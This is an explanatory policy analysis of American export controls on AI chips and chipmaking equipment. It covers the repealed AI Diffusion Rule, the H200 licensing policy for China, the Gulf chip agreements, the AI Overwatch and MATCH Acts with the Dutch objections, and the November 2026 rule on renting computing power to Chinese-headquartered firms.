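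The rule came closer than any other American chip rule to offering buyers in most of the world access to chips in return for meeting standards of conduct. A firm in Warsaw could read the standards, work out the cost of meeting them and see how many chips it would get. But the tiers also caused offence by putting ten members of the European Union in the top tier and seventeen in the middle, although goods move freely among them. Nvidia argued that caps would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Supporters of the rule replied that Huawei could barely supply the Chinese market. That was true at the time, but caps lasting several years would have given Chinese firms a reason to increase production.

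The disagreement was never settled, because BIS announced two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025 that it would not enforce it. BIS said the rule would burden American companies and downgrade dozens of countries to second-class status. Formal repeal took another eighteen months. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) gives the Federal Register citation for the repeal, and *Federal Register Watch* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) lists the repeal for 19 November.

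The Commerce Department drafted a replacement that dropped the tiers and scaled the requirements with the number of chips. According to press accounts from March 2026, orders of up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's newest chips would have received a light review. Larger orders would have needed advance clearance, and the buyer might have had to disclose its business and accept site visits. If one company wanted more than 200,000 chips in one country, the host government would have had to give security assurances and invest in AI in the United States. The department withdrew the draft the same month.

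A test by quantity had some merit. A university with 500 chips and a national data centre with 300,000 pose different risks, and such a test treats a Polish buyer like a German one. But it would also have encouraged buyers to split their orders, much as Nvidia reduced its chips' specifications to fit under a threshold.

According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored the earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. In those five, a buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt, provided the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore take delivery without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there needs one, however good its security. The Diffusion Rule also favoured American firms, but it gave the Malaysian company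 a published way to earn better treatment.

### The H200 in China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. BIS wrote the policy into its regulations the next month. Chips qualify for case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory delivers less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, at 15,832 and 4,800. The newer B200 exceeds both, at about 36,000 and 8,000. The rule publicly limits memory speed, which BIS had handled by private letter for the H20.

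Most of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that the chip is on sale in the United States, that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, and that they will not divert factory capacity from more advanced chips for American customers. The total TPP of a product shipped to China may not exceed half the total shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had sold 600,000 H200s to American users, it could send 300,000 to China. Those chips would total about 4.7 billion TPP, six times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for ordinary buyers in Poland.

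The Chinese buyer has to show that it has adequate security, will not put the chips to military use, and checks the identity of customers who use them remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before shipment to confirm their speed and memory, but it does not look at what the buyer trains on them or how.

This testing also lets the government collect the payment. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to be imported to reach an American laboratory. In January 2026 Trump placed a 25 per cent import duty on chips in a narrow performance range that includes the H200. Chips that stay in American data centres are exempt. On a chip valued at $30,000, the government collects $7,500 before the chip goes on to Shanghai.

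The charge is an import duty because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids fees for export licences. An earlier arrangement, in August 2025, conflicted with both prohibitions by requiring Nvidia and AMD to hand over 15 per cent of their revenue from weaker chips sold in China. An import duty is safer in form, but a court might still ask whether a charge on goods that enter the country only to satisfy an export licence is really a tax on exports. Nvidia is the obvious company to sue, but it has little reason to challenge a payment that lets it sell in China.

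In late February 2026, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that the company had yet to earn any revenue from them. Chinese officials were discouraging purchases, so US approval alone was not enough to secure sales. The US still allowed H200 sales case by case in early December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

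### The Gulf agreements and the export programme

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia obtained chips by negotiating with the American government. When Trump visited in May 2025, the Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would be its main users. Press reports said that up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year were under discussion. The Emirates agreed to align their national security regulations with American ones and to match their spending at home with investment in data centres in the United States.

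In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. It did not publish the detailed terms. Even at the B200's TPP, 35,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 1.26 billion. That is more than one and a half times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole middle-tier country, but well below the ceiling for an approved national company.

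G42 is also the best evidence that the prospect of chips can change a buyer's behaviour. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024, under an agreement that both governments backed, G42 had taken steps to remove Huawei equipment and sell its holdings in Chinese companies. It made these changes before most of the chips arrived, because it expected to receive them. Washington obtained a change of suppliers and partners, but neither government has announced a licence condition on how G42 tests its models or treats the people who label its data.

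The American AI Exports programme, which Trump ordered in July 2025, extends dealmaking to other countries. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications for foreign customers, and the government offers the chosen packages diplomatic help and access to public loans and guarantees. The packages still need any export licences the law requires. The programme is in principle a promising place for conduct rules, since one package covers nearly the whole production chain and the buyer receives a benefit. But the order's stated aims are American market share and less reliance on rivals' technology, and it requires security measures for the models but no labour or environmental standards.

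The four ways of granting access differ most in what the recipient has to do.

| Design | Limit on quantity | Main duties of the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre validated end user (2024) | set in the approval | security, customer checks, inspections, reports |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025, never enforced) | by country and by company | published security standard, location limits, reports, human-rights undertaking |
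| H200 policy for China (2026) | half of US shipments | no military use, security, checks on remote customers |
| Gulf agreements (2025) | negotiated | security and reporting, investment, regulatory alignment |

Every row of the table includes security because it serves the original purpose of export control. A licence fails in that purpose if the chips are stolen or diverted, so officials can require locks and customer records without a new justification. The human-rights undertaking is the only duty in the table that goes much beyond that purpose, and it disappeared along with the Diffusion Rule. Proposals to add safety conditions would have to build on the inspections and reports. That is possible, but so far officials have used those to find chips.

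### Licences as bargaining chips

Critics object that the administration now trades away controls it had justified on security grounds. If an H200 in Shanghai helps the Chinese armed forces, they argue, a 25 per cent duty does nothing to reduce the harm. The government had also agreed in July 2025 to resume sales of the H20, three months after requiring a licence for it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called that restriction "a negotiating chip" in trade talks with China.

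The Affiliates Rule also supports the charge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it in September 2025 to treat companies at least half owned by listed firms as if they were listed too, which would have closed a large gap. Within six weeks, after a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths, BIS suspended the rule for a year. It has since moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The two-month extension is easier to explain by the timing of negotiations than by any change in the danger from those subsidiaries.

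Who writes the rules has become part of the dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, has also led trade talks with China. This is weaker evidence than the Affiliates Rule, since the November rule tightened access. Still, Senate Democrats had reason to worry about what might be negotiated when Trump met President Xi Jinping in September. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that they pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi on that occasion.

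The administration replies that selling somewhat older chips while withholding the best ones also serves security, because Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's hardware depend on its software too, the revenue pays for American research, and each sale takes business from Huawei. Officials can add that ECRA lists foreign policy among the purposes of export controls, and that a concession that keeps rare earths flowing to American factories is worth having.

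Much of this depends on whether access to American chips would slow China's effort to make its own. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200 suggests that it takes the risk of dependence seriously, which supports part of the administration's reasoning, but also that it will not let that dependence form. Selling the chips would then do little to slow China's chipmaking. It could still do a lot of harm, because the H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance of the H20, and any that do arrive will add a lot of computing power.

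Bargaining also makes licences less effective at shaping conduct, even if each trade is a good one. A data-centre operator will invest in security to get chips if it believes that access depends on security. Once it sees that access depends on a summit, an investment pledge or a payment, it gains more by pursuing those than by investing in security.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, as the administration moved to license the H200. The bill would take away some of the administration's discretion over licences. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) compared it to Congress's oversight of arms sales. The committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* quoted supporters including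 Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called AI chips "strategic technologies with national security implications, not ordinary exports".

Mast offered the fuller version as an amendment to the House defence bill in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) creates two classes of chip. "Covered" chips need an individual licence for China and other countries of concern. They include any chip above the 3A090 thresholds and any chip with memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, which brings in the H20. BIS must refuse every licence for "restricted" chips, which have either a TPP of 21,000 or more, or a performance density of 21 or more and a TPP of at least 1,600.

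The density limit falls between the H200, at 19.4, and the B200, at about 22.5. It would stop Nvidia from selling half a B200, with one piece of silicon instead of two. Such a chip would have a TPP of about 18,000, which is under the TPP limit, but the same density as a full B200. The amendment also restricts any data-centre AI chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that exceeds roughly the existing 3A090 thresholds, so Nvidia could not design a new chip for China just below the amendment's higher limits.

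For a covered chip such as the H200, BIS would have to send the application and the proposed licence to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approval, or 60 days during much of the summer. The file would list the buyer, the quantity and all the licence conditions. BIS would have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly, and explain how the conditions ensure this. Given what BIS has written about military-civil fusion, few officials could honestly sign that for a large Chinese cloud company, so case-by-case review might in practice come close to denial.

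Congress could block a sale by joint resolution, but the president can veto one, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way over a president's objection. Disclosure may matter more than the vote, because legislators would see licence terms that are now mostly secret. The June text would also end existing licences for covered chips and make BIS refuse new ones within one business day. The refusals would continue until two weeks after the Commerce Department had sent Congress a strategy for competing with China in AI. That strategy must assess whether China would slow its own chip production if it could buy American chips, a question on which the administration's case depends.

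The same text would let "trusted United States persons" send chips they continue to own and control to most other countries without a licence. To qualify, a company would have to meet security standards, check its customers, keep at least half its covered computing power in the United States, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10 per cent and submit to annual audits or attestations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), the bill as Mast first introduced it, did not include the customer checks. These provisions would restore parts of the Diffusion Rule for American companies, but BIS would only have to "consider options" for extending the arrangement to allies.

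Supporters have sought to enact the bill through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senators introduced a companion bill on 30 April 2026, and FYI's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026) lists two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. In July its lead sponsor, Republican Jim Banks, added it to the Senate's version of the defence bill for fiscal 2027, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Senate Democrats then blocked that version over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. In mid-October, the Senate version had still only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National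 Defense Authorization*.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle to including the chip measures in a joint text. He signalled his support for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the momentum partly to a hearing Scott led, at which lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of chips to China. A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House backing, had got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill.

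House Republicans released the final text of the defense bill on 8 December 2026. It runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes the AI Overwatch Act and bills on tracking chips and chipmaking equipment. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) cites Chris McGuire, a former White House official, as saying it would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for the next 18 months. The Business Times describes the period as at least 18 months. The June amendment set no end date for its ban but let BIS begin revising the technical limits 24 months after the strategy reached Congress, so the final bill probably shortens that wait. As of 9 December, the bill was not law. The House could vote on it that week, and it would then need Senate approval and the president's signature.

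## Chipmaking equipment and the consent of allied governments

The United States can restrict advanced chips largely on its own, because factories everywhere need American tools to make them. It has less control over chipmaking tools, because some of the most important come from the Netherlands and Japan. Keeping those tools out of China requires either the agreement of the Dutch and Japanese governments or enough American pressure to override their objections.

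### Why machines are a stronger chokepoint

Blocking the export of a lithography machine to China denies the country every chip the machine would have printed over a working life of perhaps twenty years, while stopping a crate of AI chips keeps out only that batch. The machines are also much easier to track than chips. Nvidia sells processors by the million, and a smuggler can carry several in a suitcase. ASML sells a few hundred lithography systems a year, the largest weigh well over 100 tonnes, and its engineers help keep them running.

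The finest detail a lithography machine can print depends on its light and its lens:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k reflects how well the factory has tuned its process, and it can't go below 0.25 for a single exposure. Immersion machines, the best of the deep ultraviolet (DUV) type, use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With k at 0.3, they print features about 43 nanometres wide. A standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine uses 13.5-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.33, so at the same k it prints features about 12 nanometres wide. EUV light is very hard to produce. A laser has to hit droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and because air and glass absorb the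 light, it has to travel through a vacuum between mirrors made by the German company Zeiss.

A factory without EUV can still print finer features by exposing each layer several times and fitting new lines between the old ones. SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips (the number is a generation name, not a measurement) this way, as TSMC had at first. Each extra exposure takes time, adds expense and risks misalignment. Denying China EUV therefore made advanced chips more expensive there but still possible, so governments have argued since 2023 mostly about the immersion machines used for this method. ASML sells most of these machines and Nikon sells a few, while no Chinese company makes comparable ones in volume. Press reports in late 2025 described a Chinese EUV prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

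A factory that already has chipmaking machines still depends on the companies that made them. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a 2026 analysis of a bill in Congress, explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate tools and swap parts. Some experts think that China's advanced factories would lose the use of their foreign tools within a year if this support stopped. The analysis gives a reason to doubt this, which is that most of the engineers are Chinese and hired locally, so the factories could employ them directly at higher pay.

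Parts would be harder to replace than people. The laser in an ASML immersion machine wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, and Gigaphoton in Japan. Beijing RSLaser might supply a substitute, and unauthorised copies of other parts are widely traded. Chinese firms already make etching and deposition tools at or near the standard that advanced chips require, so factories that lost service on foreign tools could slowly switch to Chinese ones. They have no similar alternative for lithography. Nobody has tried cutting off service on this scale, and the one-year estimate is a guess, but a gradual loss of output seems more likely than a sudden halt.

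### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments already had a common list of sensitive equipment under the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it left out immersion lithography machines. The arrangement, which 42 countries have joined since 1996, replaced COCOM, the committee through which Western governments restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, then write them into their own law and decide licence applications for themselves. Unlike COCOM members, they cannot veto one another's exports.

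The Wassenaar list covers any lithography machine for wafers that uses light shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes EUV machines. At 193 nanometres or longer, it covers a machine only if the formula above gives 45 nanometres or less, with k fixed at 0.35. For an immersion machine, the formula gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, so the list does not cover it. Good factories achieve a much lower k, so they can print finer features with the machine than the formula indicates.

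Correcting this would require the consent of every member, including Russia. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, an early-2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes consensus as unfeasible on anything of geopolitical importance while Russia takes part. Members can usually add items only once a year, and even an uncontroversial item can take up to three years. Removing Russia would not solve everything, because the arrangement's founding document forbids directing it against any state or group of states, and American chip policy is openly aimed at China.

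Like-minded governments now work around the deadlock by agreeing on an item informally and adding it to their national lists in parallel. Officials call this "Wassenaar minus one". Germany listed a group of quantum and semiconductor technologies in July 2024, and the United States followed with a similar group that September. BIS paired its new controls with a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent ones, which made it easier for them to trade those goods with the United States. In September 2025 the European Commission added several items to the EU's common list that opposition within Wassenaar had kept off the international list. This approach is faster than waiting for Russia to agree, but governments still choose their own wording and start dates, and buyers can exploit the differences.

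### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. In 2019, after American lobbying, it declined to renew the company's export licence. It needed no new law to do this because EUV was on the Wassenaar list.

Immersion machines required a new rule. In early 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an unpublished understanding, and both allies announced controls in March. Japan's controls covered 23 types of equipment and took effect in July. The Dutch regulation took effect in September and covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less. Overlay is the error in aligning one layer of a chip with another, which matters a great deal when a factory prints each layer in several passes.

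Chinese factories bought equipment in the months between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* analysis of customs data showing that China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose 72 per cent, from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, with most of them coming from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of the increase probably went to factories for older chips that China was building anyway. But the timing fits stockpiling, and it shows how announcing a control months before enforcing it gives buyers time to stock up.

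The allied controls were also narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal would not restrict Dutch or Japanese citizens who helped Chinese factories make advanced chips. It also would not include controls on named companies or on supplying China's own toolmakers. Dutch and Japanese firms could therefore keep selling goods and services that their American competitors could not. American officials also applied a presumption of denial to license applications for most advanced items, while Japan, according to press reports that CSIS cites, did not.

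The Dutch government later closed part of the gap. In October 2023 the United States claimed jurisdiction over somewhat older immersion machines, with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometres, if they contained any American content and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. ASML then needed Washington's permission to ship these machines from the Netherlands. The American rule did not apply if the exporting country controlled the machines itself. In September 2024 the Dutch government added them to its own control list, which returned the licensing decision to the Netherlands.

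### What allied governments can legally do

Allied governments have weaker legal powers than the United States, but usually enough to control exports of a machine if they want to. The Netherlands acted under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state restrict exports of unlisted goods for public security or human rights reasons. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law. The table mostly follows CSIS's comparison.

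| Country | Items outside the international lists | Named companies | Controls by end use | Services and work by citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | yes | Entity List, on broad grounds | weapons, military, advanced chips in China | weapons, advanced chips in China |
| Netherlands, Germany | yes, under Article 9 | only through sanctions | mainly weapons and military | weapons of mass destruction |
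| Japan | yes | weapons of mass destruction, some military | weapons and military | weapons of mass destruction |
| South Korea | yes | narrower than the Entity List | weapons and military | weapons of mass destruction, plus a law on industrial secrets |
| Taiwan | yes, partly China-wide | Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 | weapons and military | weapons of mass destruction, plus separate limits on work for China's chip industry |

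The last column explains much of the trouble over servicing. American law has long required citizens to get a licence before supporting foreign programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS declared that helping China to make advanced chips could count as such support, even if no American goods were involved. CSIS calls this a novel judgment, and the allies have not adopted it. An American engineer therefore needs a licence to repair a machine in Shanghai, while Dutch controls on services do not cover a Dutch engineer doing the same job.

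South Korea and Taiwan restrict their citizens in other ways. South Korea has repeatedly used its industrial technology law to stop firms from transferring know-how to China, in order to protect Korean companies' competitive position. Taiwan limits what its firms and engineers may do for the Chinese chip industry under rules separate from its export controls. Both governments had commercial reasons to act, so they did not have to accept the American theory about weapons.

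An export control list by itself is easy to get around. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. CSIS cites a World Bank analysis that found Japanese companies had moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Germany has a similar problem. Its companies supply mirrors and lasers for ASML's machines, but these parts go to the Netherlands as ordinary trade inside the EU, and the Dutch government decides where the finished machines go.

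### The MATCH Act

U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would give allied governments a deadline for adopting equivalent controls. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the House version in April 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties, and a bipartisan group of senators introduced a companion bill. The Commerce and State Departments would have 60 days to list the equipment and Chinese factories covered, and would have to start talks at once with every allied country that makes such equipment. By 150 days after enactment, they would have to certify that all those countries had adopted equivalent controls, or name the ones that had not. A single waiver could add 90 days if an ally was taking concrete steps. If the April text had become law on 31 December 2026, the deadline would have fallen on 30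 May 2027, or 28 August with the waiver.

If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would impose the controls itself, and the bill gives officials two ways to do so. They could claim jurisdiction over the whole machine, which is easy to justify because the bill requires only that it contain some American content or a single chip presumed to come from American technology. They could also restrict what foreign manufacturers do with essential American components. For instance, Cymer makes light sources in San Diego, so the Commerce Department could forbid it to supply lasers for machines bound for China without claiming authority over the rest of the machine.

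Much of this power already exists. In December 2024 BIS extended its jurisdiction to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any chip made with American tools, which in effect covers all such equipment. It exempted the Netherlands, Japan and a number of other countries, but not South Korea. The MATCH Act would require officials to use this power, which they have so far been free not to use.

The April text covers equipment that China and other countries of concern do not make in volume to the market leader's standard. It specifically includes all immersion machines, whatever their overlay, and some etching and deposition tools. It would also stop nearly all supplies and service to factories that make advanced chips and to any factory that has ever belonged to companies such as SMIC, Huawei or the memory maker CXMT. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor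 Technology* explains that the bill covers whole companies because a chipmaker can buy a machine for an older factory and later move it to an advanced one, which controls on individual factories would miss.

The definition of servicing is broad enough to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and even passing on good maintenance practice. Existing foreign-owned factories in China are exempt, which protects Samsung and SK Hynix. If an ally later adopted the controls, American officials could lift the American controls on that ally's exports. The act would expire after five years.

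Congress has softened the bill since April. A House committee dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes in very cold wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The version that House Republicans put in the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 8 December is milder still. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told Reuters that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld).

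부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a South Korean newspaper report, lists immersion machines and advanced bonding machines, which join stacked chips, among the tools named in that version. It also mentions the 150-day deadline for regulations, the extension of US controls to allies that do not follow, and the exemption for existing foreign-owned factories. Bonding machines matter for high-bandwidth memory, and their makers include BESI in the Netherlands and Hanmi in South Korea, so the bill now affects a Korean toolmaker although it exempts existing Korean-owned factories. Neither chamber had passed the bill by 9 December, and early accounts do not make clear how much of the ban on servicing survives.

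### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government objects mainly on the grounds that the Netherlands should decide for itself what Dutch companies may export. By June, its ministers were in Washington over the bill for the second time (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November, the government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress.

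IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was going to Washington that week to try to block the measure. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had also insisted that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. According to the article, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the measure too broad and said it might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. House Republicans published the defence bill, including the measure, later on 8 December.

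China also provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the threatened sales at up to $9 billion. The argument about sovereignty can still be sincere, since a government can believe that it should control its own exports and also want its largest company to keep a profitable market. But the Dutch government's objection in principle has not stopped it from accepting American influence and agreeing to controls on EUV and most immersion machines.

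The bill's supporters reply that Washington has tried persuasion for years. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, presents it as a way to close the gap between American and allied controls. American toolmakers also have an interest in closing that gap, because Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA cannot service advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. ChinaTalk reports that service in China can bring in as much as a quarter of a company's income.

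Compulsion has failed before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is different, partly because talks have gone on since the Biden administration. It also argues that the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security, while machine sales to China matter mostly to a few companies. The second point is more persuasive. ASML is also more exposed than the pipeline's builders were, because it cannot make its machines without American parts. Washington could probably force ASML to comply, but that would give the Netherlands and other countries a strong reason to design American parts out of future machines.

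### What brings allies along

Allies have adopted controls most readily where they shared the American view of the danger. The Dutch and Japanese governments accepted that the best machines had military importance, and their own security laws allowed them to restrict those machines. They did not accept that every repair in an advanced Chinese factory contributes to weapons, and their controls generally do not extend to such repairs.

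American pressure has worked best when it left allied officials in charge. The clearest case is the Dutch listing of September 2024. The United States had first claimed jurisdiction over the older machines, and that jurisdiction ended when the Netherlands imposed its own licence requirement. The MATCH Act would similarly let allies avoid American jurisdiction by adopting their own controls. But it demands much more, and the threat is public, so a Dutch minister who gave way would find it harder to present the result as a Dutch decision.

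Compensation has played a small part. Washington has offered exemptions and easier licensing, but it is not known to have offered ASML or Tokyo Electron payment for lost sales. The Senate version of the bill emphasized positive incentives more, which might help with servicing, where the allies' commercial interest most clearly conflicts with the American request. Promising to hold American competitors to the same limits would not help much, because they already face stricter ones.

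An American proposal to make machine sales depend on labour or safety standards in the buyer's factory would start from a weaker position. The human-rights ground in Article 9 might give European governments the legal power to impose such a condition. But the allies have not agreed that these standards are a security matter, and their toolmakers would lose orders to any competitor whose government stayed out.

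## Control of computing power rented across borders

A Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips in 2025 could still rent them. An operator would buy Nvidia processors, install them in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and sell time on them. An engineer in Hangzhou could upload training data, run a job on several thousand chips and download the finished model. The chips never left Malaysia, where the operator could lawfully have them.

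Export controls apply to goods, software and technology. BIS had not applied them to rented computing power because it held that a customer who rents computing time receives a service, not the computer. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, traces this view to a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that data centres in South-East Asia could legally supply computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until BIS acted on 16 November 2026.

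There was a reasonable case for leaving the gap open. An operator can cut off a tenant at any moment and can see roughly how much computing the tenant uses, whereas nobody can cut off access to a chip already shipped to a Chinese buyer. Chinese developers who rent American chips also have less reason to buy Huawei's. But a tenant keeps the models it trains, so a Chinese laboratory would still have had its model if Washington had made the operator evict it after a training run.

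### Earlier attempts

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The idea came from a 2021 executive order on hackers, who often rent American servers to hide where they are. Under the proposal, a provider such as Amazon would have collected each foreign customer's name, address and payment details and required its foreign resellers to do the same. It would also have told the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. That last duty rested on a later executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The proposal would have shown officials who was renting from American companies, but it did not cover a Malaysian operator that ran its own chips.

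The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to let BIS control remote access to a listed item much as it controls exports, so that renting the item could itself require a licence. The House of Representatives passed one version of the bill in September 2024 and another in January 2026.

BIS also tried to narrow the gap through guidance. In May 2025 it warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a foreign data centre would train models for weapons or military intelligence on behalf of a Chinese company. The warning applies only if the supplier knows the purpose, but BIS had argued in October 2022 that sellers often cannot tell whether a Chinese customer's purpose is military. A data centre's operator is even less likely to know, because it sees only a remote customer's account.

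### The data-centre control

BIS's rule of November 2026 drops the test of military purpose and instead applies based on where the customer has its headquarters. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, on 19 November, though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that BIS cited ECRA as its authority for skipping the usual notice.

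The central provision is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. It requires a licence to export an advanced AI chip, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country if the person doing so knows that a data centre will use it to provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. The rule applies wherever the data centre is located. According to BIS, it covers indirect as well as direct access, so an operator cannot avoid it by renting to a Singaporean reseller that it knows will supply a company in Shenzhen.

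"Knowledge" again includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the test applies at the time of each transaction. If a server maker sells to a Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers and the operator signs a Chinese customer a year later, the server maker has done nothing wrong, but the operator then needs the licence. American regulations count a change in an item's use or user within a country as a "transfer", even if nobody moves the item. Morrison Foerster explains that the control therefore applies to whichever company holds the chips when their use changes, even if it took no part in the original export.

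This definition let BIS regulate a service without waiting for Congress. BIS put a condition on the computer itself that stays with it for as long as it is abroad, rather than declaring that renting out a computer is an export. But a chip that goes from Texas to a data centre in Virginia is never exported, so the new section does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting it there. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over that rental too.

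### How much is significant

The rule sets the limit at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so a Chinese customer can use up to 757 of them before the operator needs a licence. For the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is roughly 333 chips. Nvidia sells chips of that kind in racks of 72, so four racks are within the limit and five exceed it.

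DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s with a combined TPP of about 32.4 million, or 2.7 times the limit. The company reports that training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or a little under two months on that cluster. On 757 H100s, the same work would take about five months. The limit would therefore slow a project of that size without preventing it. Developers now train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips or more, and renting at that scale clearly requires a licence.

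TPP measures how fast chips can calculate, not how much work they do over time. A customer that rents 757 H100s around the clock for a year uses about 6.6 million chip-hours and stays within the limit, while one that rents 5,000 for a week uses only 840,000 chip-hours but exceeds it. BIS may have preferred a measure of speed because an operator can check it by counting chips, whereas a limit on total use would require a running log for every customer. But customers who can spread their work over time can do a lot of computing without a licence.

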